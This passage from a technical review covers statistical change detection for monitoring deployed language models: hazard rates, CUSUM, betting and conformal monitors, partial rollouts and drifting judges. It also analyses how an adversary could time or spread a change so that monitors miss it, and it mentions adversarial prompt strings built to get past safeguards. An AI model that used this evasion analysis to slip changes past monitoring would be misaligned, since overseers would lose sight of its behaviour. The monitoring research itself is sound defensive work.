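which is more than seven times the hazard of a lasting change. After 30 days without a reversal, the provider has probably decided to keep the change, and the overall hazard is down to about 1/5,600. The 20% is only an assumption, but any mixture of short-lived and lasting changes gives a falling hazard.

Storing the old refusal rate helps more than adjusting the hazard. A detector that starts every run with a Beta(1,1) prior uses about 4 nats of evidence to learn the new rate. When the rate falls from 5% back to 2%, each answer supplies only 0.012 nats, so a detector whose prior favours the old rate needs about 330 fewer answers. The prior should still allow for new rates, because a repair doesn't always restore the old behaviour exactly. For example, Anthropic fixed the compiler bug by replacing an approximate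 calculation with an exact one, which may slightly change the set of tokens the model samples from.

### Changes that reach only some requests

A system-prompt edit changes each conversation it reaches abruptly, but it may not reach them all at once. OpenAI finished withdrawing the GPT-4o update for free users overnight and planned to finish for paying users later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In data pooled from both groups, the old behaviour would have returned in stages.

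Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The share also differed between platforms, never exceeding 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service or 0.0004% on Google's.

A change takes much longer to detect when it affects only some requests. Suppose the assistant refuses 5% of misrouted requests and 2% of all others. The table uses a hazard of one in a million per answer, 100 graded answers an hour, and a detector that is given the overall refusal rates before and after the change.

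| Share of requests misrouted | Overall refusal rate | Answers needed for even odds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.02% | 9.4 million | Over 10 years |
| 16% | 2.48% | 25,000 | 10.5 days |
| 100% | 5% | 850 | 8.5 hours |

The information in each answer is roughly proportional to the square of the share of answers affected. No choice of hazard rate can make up for the information lost when that share is small. Monitoring each group of servers separately would solve the problem, because every answer from the faulty group would then count in full, but outsiders usually can't tell which servers answered them.

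Misrouting also makes answers depend on one another. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. An auditor who tests from a single account could therefore see a severe fault or none at all.

The faults of 2026 were partial in other ways. The bug that deleted reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. After that idle period, the model lost more of its earlier reasoning with every turn, so its behaviour could worsen gradually within a session. The lower default effort affected only users who had not chosen a setting, though most kept the default. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect of the three problems "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation".

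The assumption of abrupt change therefore holds for many individual requests but often fails for pooled traffic. It may fail more often in future, since Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for any change that could reduce the model's intelligence. Gradual rollouts make new faults less harmful but harder for outsiders to detect.

### When the requests change

Changes in what users ask can affect a monitor of live traffic, a problem that a fixed test prompt avoids. Tschisgale and Wulff cite earlier work that found more use of conversational AI during working hours and on weekdays. A higher number of requests needn't by itself affect the refusal rate. The mix of requests probably varies too, since people ask different things at work and at home, but how much is an open question.

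Even a modest weekly cycle in the mix of questions could make a detector report many changes when the provider has changed nothing. The assistant from the opening section refuses half of all questions about drug doses and 1% of everything else. If dose questions make up 2% of weekday traffic and 5% of weekend traffic, its refusal rate is 2.0% on weekdays and 3.5% at weekends. With a hazard of one in a million per answer, a detector that knows both rates would reach even odds of a change about 30 hours into the weekend, early on Sunday. It would then detect the return to normal during the following week. That adds up to over 100 apparent changes a year.

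School terms could have a similar effect, with more homework questions in September and fewer in July. This is conjecture, and it would be hard to check with a monitor because one year of data contains only one summer. Weekly cycles are much easier to learn, since a year contains 52 of them.

Requests can also drift slowly as a service attracts new users or its existing users learn what works. Xie argues that such drift calls for continuous monitoring but gives no measurements of it. Tschisgale and Wulff kept the prompt and model version fixed and found no significant trend in scores on one physics problem over three months. A test on one problem can't show that models never drift, but the result is consistent with the idea that slow drift comes mainly from users. Slow drift has no change point, so no hazard rate suits it.

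### An adversary who chooses the moment

A hazard rate treats the timing of a change as random, but an attacker can choose when to make one. The closest dated examples of this are the three harmful changes to Grok's system prompt on X in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* dates the earlier unauthorized edit to February and reports that whoever made the May edit got around xAI's review process.

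The May edit came at 3:15 a.m., well outside the hours when incidents usually peak. Nobody has shown that the person chose that time to avoid notice, and two unauthorized edits are too few to establish a pattern. Still, they show that a hazard rate based on a company's normal release process would miss some important changes.

An attacker who knows a monitor's hazard function can act when the hazard is lowest. With the two-phase hazard, that is immediately after a legitimate update, when the detector assigns zero probability to another change. A simple protection is to keep the hazard at or above a tenth of its average. The attacker can then gain at most 2.3 nats, which delays detection by about 140 answers in the refusal example. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure also protects against this attack because it treats all change times as equally likely, which leaves no period of low hazard to exploit.

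An attacker can also make the change gradual, for example by slowly increasing the share of harmful requests. This would be harder to counter than clever timing, since a small change hinders detection far more than a low hazard rate does.

### One cause, many endpoints

Services from the same provider often fail together. Chu and colleagues found that Claude had an outage on 24 of the 25 days when Anthropic's API had one. If the two had failed independently, both would have had outages on about two of those days. OpenAI's services were better isolated, with an API outage on 31 of the 63 days when ChatGPT had one.

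Chu and colleagues report no correlation between providers' outages. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of Claude's 29 outage days, when three would be expected by chance, but both services fail more often on weekdays. If all their outages came on weekdays, between four and five shared days would be expected by chance, and seven would not be unusual.

Microsoft's incidents were far more contained. Ranganathan and colleagues found that 96% affected a single endpoint. Shared faults still occurred in late August 2026, when several Claude models produced errors at the same time (Notebookcheck, 2026).

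A single fault can also lower the quality of several models that share hardware. The misconfiguration that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers affected Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, all starting on August 25, 2025. It affected only the servers behind Anthropic's own API, so customers who used the same models through other companies' platforms were not affected.

A monitor that watches several endpoints should raise the hazard for the others when one of them changes. Anthropic's API had a 6% chance of an outage on an average day, but an 83% chance on days when Claude had one. That is a difference of 4.3 nats in log-odds, far larger than any weekday pattern. These figures are for outages, and the equivalent for model changes is unknown. In Chauvin and colleagues' audit, only two of the 37 suspected changes are known duplicates. If more of the 37 had shared causes, the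 audit contains fewer independent events than it appears to, and its estimate of the hazard rate is less certain.

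## Detectors tested on AI behaviour, with and without a hazard rate

Ten literature searches found no published test of the Bayesian detector on the output of a language model or an agent built on one. tianpan.co's *Why Your LLM Alerting Is Always Two Weeks Late* (2026) recommends the detector to engineers and asserts that it works well on measures of model quality, but this advice is no substitute for measured delays and false-alarm rates.

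The closest controlled test is in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), which used the Bayesian detector as a baseline in tasks where a robot's partner switches behaviour. The detector located 58% of the switches to within three time steps, while the fastest methods located over 82%. But using it still cut collisions after a switch from 2.34 to 1.06 per episode, about as much as the faster methods did.

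*Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a pitfall in running such a test. With a hazard of 0.001, the probability of run length zero stayed at exactly 0.001 through a jump of six standard deviations, as it should mathematically. But the software capped run lengths at 500, and past that point the same probability averaged 0.011 and sometimes reached 1. This is probably because the software dropped the longest run before rescaling the probabilities, so a long quiet period could end with most of the probability discarded. Adding the dropped probability to the longest remaining run would avoid this.

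### The cumulative-sum chart

Most tests on AI data use rules that need no hazard rate. The oldest is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In the refusal example it works as follows:

1. Start a running score at zero.
2. After each answer, add the logarithm of the outcome's probability after the change divided by its probability before. A refusal adds 0.92 and an answered request subtracts 0.03.
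3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $b$.

In symbols, with $W_t$ for the score after answer number $t$ and $L_t$ for the ratio of probabilities in step 2,

$$W_t=\max(W_{t-1}+\log L_t,\;0)$$

If the observations are independent and the assumed refusal rates are correct, false alarms are on average at least $e^b$ observations apart, regardless of how often changes occur. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when the false-alarm limit is strict, no rule with the same limit can have a much shorter worst-case detection delay.

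With a threshold of 13.8, false alarms in the refusal example are at least a million answers apart on average, or nearly 14 months. The delay after a jump to 5% is about 850 answers. With a hazard of one in a million, the Bayesian detector takes just as long to reach even odds, because both rules need 13.8 nats of evidence. But a developer can set the threshold by choosing a tolerable number of false alarms, without knowing how often the provider changes the model, as setting the hazard would require.

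*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied CUSUM within single answers to find the token at which a model starts to make things up. The test data were 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a passage that human annotators had marked as invented. The detectors used 33 features of each token, such as its log probability. With thresholds that allowed one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, a CUSUM on the output of a small neural network raised its alarm an average of 11.5 tokens after the onset, compared with 30.8 tokens for a simple linear classifier without a running sum.

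These averages leave out the onsets that a detector missed, and the CUSUM caught only 24% of all onsets. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the text, the detectors' average delays rise to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit was also generous. It allowed one alarm per 100 faithful tokens, and the texts average about 120 tokens, so a detector could raise roughly one false alarm in every clean text.

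Lorden's bound for these features is 1.3 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats available from each invented token's features. Rescaling the score can't recover the rest.

Itkin's data also include a measured hazard for AI output. The probability that an invented token follows a faithful one is about 0.0044, and an invented passage lasts 11 tokens on average. Letting the probability depend on up to four earlier tokens instead of one barely improved the fit. This supports a constant hazard over a few tokens, but it doesn't test whether invention becomes more likely towards the end of a long text.

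CUSUM can also screen prompts for strings that attackers sometimes append to get past a model's safeguards. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) sums how far the model's uncertainty about each token exceeds a baseline, and takes the point where the sum last reset to zero as the start of the appended string. In one example, CUSUM detected a fluent attack that a rule based on averages over short windows missed.

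### Agents and clinical models

An agent carries out a task in steps, often by calling software tools. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) recorded 2,823 runs of live agents. A monitor learned from healthy runs to predict what the next step would look like, and a CUSUM added up the prediction errors. It caught 48% to 100% of cases where an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases where an agent received the wrong document.

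Dubey calibrated the monitor on one small open model and then tested it on another model, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. Recalibrating it on the second model fixed most of this. A provider that replaces the model behind an agent without notice could therefore make a monitor of this kind fail. The rise in alarms would be a good sign that the model had changed, though the operator might first look for a fault in the agent.

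A simple check, which recomputed each run's stated total from the results the tools had returned, did better than the statistical methods on the failures it could cover. It caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the CUSUM monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

*KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to watch for growing unfairness in models that predict clinical risk, comparing patients with public or no insurance to commercially insured patients. At its reference threshold, the monitor caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. Almost all the false alarms came from groups of patients in which it missed no shifts, so one threshold did not suit all the data.

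### Monitoring by betting

A CUSUM needs to know what the data will look like after a change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, remove this requirement by letting the monitor learn what to look for as it goes:

1. Before each new observation, use the earlier ones to choose a scoring function that should give higher values after a change.
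2. Score the new observation and subtract the average score of a calibration set, a sample collected before monitoring began. The result is the return $r_t$.
3. Add one unit to the monitor's wealth $M$ and multiply the total by $1+\lambda r_t$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen level $1/\alpha$.

The wealth therefore follows

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t)$$

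As long as nothing changes, the expected return is zero, so the expected wealth grows only by the units added. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\alpha$ observations, even though the monitor keeps revising its scoring function. Zhou and colleagues prove this for very large calibration sets, but sets of 30 were enough in their experiments.

This recursion is closely related to the Bayesian one. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) notes that dividing the odds in Shiryaev's method by the assumed hazard rate, and letting that rate shrink to zero, gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. This statistic has the same form as the wealth, with the likelihood ratio in place of $1+\lambda r_t$. In the refusal example, the two are identical when a refusal is scored as 1 and any other answer as 0, with $\lambda$ = 1.53 and a known refusal rate of 2%.

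Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds and clinical notes. In the reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest monitor asked a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about what had changed, and soon found the right one. A fixed monitor was slow, even though it measured similarity to a written description of the true shift.

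The clinical notes came from AI scribes that draft notes for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers built streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. Of the tests described here, this one is the most similar to a provider changing a deployed model.

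However, a calibration set of 30 answers would be far too small for rare refusals. At a refusal rate of 2%, there is a 55% chance that the set contains no refusals. In that case the estimated rate is zero, so answered requests never reduce the wealth and every refusal raises it. With the bet size that Zhou and colleagues used ($\lambda$ = 0.5) and an alarm level of 10,000, a false alarm would typically come within several hundred answers. If the set contains two refusals, the estimated rate is 6.7%, and a real jump to 5% looks like an improvement. Monitoring rare events this way takes thousands of calibration answers.

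### Conformal test martingales

Another family of methods needs neither a hazard rate nor the distribution before the change. A conformal test martingale works with ranks:

1. Give each observation a score for how unusual it is.
2. Rank the new score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random, and express the rank as a number between 0 and 1, called a p-value.
3. Bet that the p-values will bunch up in one part of that range. If they do, the wealth grows.
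4. Accumulate the bets as a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and raise an alarm at a threshold.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) relies on p-values that, before a change, are independent and evenly spread, whatever distribution the data come from. A threshold of 10,000 then keeps false alarms at least 10,000 observations apart on average. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the observations is equally probable.

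In the refusal example, refusals get the lowest ranks, so 2% of p-values fall below 0.02 before the change. When the refusal rate jumps to 5%, more p-values fall below 0.02 at first, but the new answers also join the pool used for ranking. If the jump comes after 500 answers, the pool's refusal rate reaches 3.9% after another 850, and a refusal no longer looks so unusual. A conformal monitor therefore works best when it ranks new answers against a long record from before the change, or against a fixed one.

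A weekly cycle in users' questions breaks exchangeability even if the provider changes nothing. An alarm would then be technically correct, because the order of the answers does matter, but useless to someone looking for model updates. *WATCH* (2025) develops weighted versions that, according to Zhou and colleagues, allow the definition of "no change" to adapt. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats the alarm only as evidence that the distribution has changed, and leaves the choice between retraining and recalibration to the user.

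### Simple thresholds and null tests

More elaborate ways of accumulating evidence don't always improve detection. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, compares monitors for unsafe output on mathematical reasoning and on attempts to provoke harmful answers. A calibrated threshold on a second model's score was competitive with more advanced sequential tests. This may be because each unsafe answer is obvious enough to detect with little accumulated evidence. A rise in the refusal rate is harder to detect this way, since one refusal is only weak evidence of it.

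With default settings, a detector can also miss drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of daily checks on tabular data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single variable, raised few false alarms and detected up to 90% of days with drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, another popular test, also raised very few false alarms but detected almost no drift.

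A null test measures false alarms by comparing two independent samples from one unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses it to check a method for detecting changes in a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to accept oversight. Two of the method's three test batteries contain 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. The null test showed no difference, and the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

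Jerry Kaplan, who designed the instrument, produced real shifts by training two small open models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful. One model reasons before it answers by default. With reasoning on, its answers showed no effect until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share grew. A monitor that tests only the default setting could therefore miss a change, whatever its hazard rate.

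The instrument compares two dates, so it provides no rule for when to raise an alarm in a continuous stream. But repeated null tests on a frozen model would show how often a monitor's threshold produces false alarms, without assuming how often changes occur.

### What a correct hazard rate adds

When changes come at a constant, known hazard, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest possible average delay for its false-alarm limit, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* notes. Its alarms are also easy to interpret, because with a 95% threshold at most one in 20 comes before a real change.

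That guarantee depends on the hazard being right. Suppose false alarms come as often as the earlier bound allows, about once in $19/h$ answers for an assumed hazard $h$. If the assumed hazard is $k$ times the true one, the chance that a false alarm comes before the next real change is about $k/(k+19)$. That chance is 5% for a correct hazard, 34% for one ten times too high and 84% for one 100 times too high. The guarantees for CUSUM, betting and conformal monitors concern the time between false alarms, so a wrong belief about how often changes happen can't invalidate them, but they don't give the probability that a particular alarm is real.

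A hazard learned on one model may also be wrong for another. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how long agents would wait before they gave in and ate, over 20 simulated minutes. GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly flat hazard of giving in. The hazard for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B was concentrated in the first two or three minutes, while the hazard for Llama-3.1-8B peaked early and again after minute 14. The shape of a hazard can therefore differ this much between systems that do the same job, although these were failures within a task rather than changes to the model.

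### A monitor that uses the release calendar

The strongest argument for a hazard rate is that it can include information missing from the data, such as the date of an announced release. A monitor can use this information by letting the hazard $h$ in the earlier formula for Shiryaev's odds vary from answer to answer.

Suppose the background hazard is one in a million per answer, and an announced release has a 30% chance of raising refusals from 2% to 5%. A provider could estimate the 30% from its own past releases, but an outsider would have to guess. At the first answer after the release, the odds that refusals have risen jump to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Reaching even odds then takes only 0.85 nats of evidence, or about 50 answers.

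| When the change could come | Chance of a change | Answers to even odds | Answers to a 95% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any answer without an announcement | 1 in a million per answer | 850 | 1,030 |
| At the exact moment of an announced release | 30% | 50 | 230 |
| At some point in the three days after an announcement | 30% in total | 620 | 800 |

The last row assumes 100 graded answers an hour and spreads the 30% evenly over 7,200 answers. Most of the advantage disappears because the monitor is no longer given the exact point where the new version starts, so knowing the exact time of a release matters more than knowing that one is near. A gradual rollout would cause the same problem.

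Just after a release, a single refusal raises the odds of a change from 0.43 to 1.07, so even odds would be a poor alarm threshold. With a 95% threshold, a release that leaves the refusal rate unchanged has at most a 2.3% chance of causing a false alarm. After such a release, the estimated probability of a change falls from 30% to 1% in about 310 answers.

The monitor needs a nonzero background hazard between releases because some changes appear on no release calendar, as with Anthropic's routing error and the edits to Grok's system prompt. Suppose the hazard is set to zero between releases, and the provider makes an unannounced change 30 days after a harmless release. By then, 72,000 ordinary answers have supplied about 870 nats of evidence against a change at the release. Because the model allows no later change, the new refusals must first outweigh all of that evidence. This would take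 more than three weeks, and the monitor would then date the change to the wrong month. With a background hazard of one in a million, reaching even odds of a change takes about 850 answers, or 8.5 hours.

A betting monitor can use the release calendar without making its false-alarm guarantee depend on the 30% being right. It would add one unit of wealth at each ordinary answer and about 430,000 at each release, and raise an alarm at 19 million. If nothing changes, its expected wealth can't exceed the total added. That total is about 3 million over a year with five releases, so the chance of a false alarm that year is at most 16%, even if releases never affect refusals. If the 30% is wrong, the monitor only detects changes more slowly or uses up part of its false-alarm allowance.

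### Answers that depend on one another

All these calculations treat answers as independent. Xie argues that even exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier replies and each prompt may depend on previous ones. Xie proposes looking for changes in how each score depends on the past.

Similar requests can cause many more false alarms. In the refusal example, a CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 raises an alarm after 16 refusals in a row. This would almost never happen by chance if requests were independent, but one user who sends 20 near-identical requests could cause it. With one such user a day, false alarms would come daily instead of once in 14 months or more. Setting the hazard rate from the release calendar makes this worse. A 95% alarm takes 19 refusals in a row at ordinary times, but only five just after a release, when many users may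 be trying the same new feature.

Grouping related answers helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats a question and all its paraphrases as one unit because their answers are correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, its 180 prompts would provide only as much information as about 51 independent ones. A monitor of live traffic could similarly count each user at most once an hour.

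Standard corrections for dependence can also overshoot. Itkin found a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens' scores, and the usual long-run formula predicted a detection delay of about 126 tokens. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, less than a tenth of that, because detection happened before the correlations had time to average out. Setting the threshold by replaying real traffic from a period without known changes is safer than relying on a formula.

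### When the judge changes

Many monitors use a second language model to judge the answers, and that model can change too. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system at the retailer Target that grades product recommendations every four hours. They warn that the provider may replace the model behind the judge without notice. When they gave GPT-5 a prompt tuned for another model, the judge's ability to separate bad recommendations from good ones fell from 0.836 to 0.528, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

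MOSS compares each run with the previous seven days and warns if the average score falls by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. To catch slow drift, it also compares the last seven days with the last 30 and warns at a gap of one point. Nesen and colleagues chose these thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured detection delays or false alarms. The checks could also trigger a warning if the judge became stricter while the recommender stayed the same.

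The same ambiguity affects the refusal example. If an updated judge starts to label 3% of ordinary answers as refusals, the measured rate rises from 2% to about 5% although the assistant has not changed. If the judge and the assistant are both served models that each change about once in 10,000 hours, the measured data could change twice as often as the assistant does, and half of those changes would come from the judge.

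Regrading a fixed set of old answers separates the two causes, since only the judge can alter those grades. Nesen and colleagues recommend this alongside their own checks. In a single pass over 500 archived answers that contain no refusals, the updated judge would wrongly label about 15 as refusals. A provider could also monitor the judge's endpoint with Chauvin and colleagues' hourly log-probability test.

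Even a judge that never changes can delay detection of a change in the assistant. Dubey measured one that caught 55% of agent failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. Refusals are probably easier to recognise, but with those error rates, the jump from 2% to 5% would be measured as a rise from 6.0% to 7.5%. Each answer would then supply about a ninth as much evidence, so reaching even odds would take three days instead of 8.5 hours.

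Human labels can correct for the judge's errors, though they cost more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a limited number of human labels with a second model's grades to monitor a question-answering model. The method raised alarms significantly sooner and kept the false-alarm rate below its 15% target throughout. Protecting against a change in the judge requires continued human labelling, because labels from before the change measure the old judge's errors.
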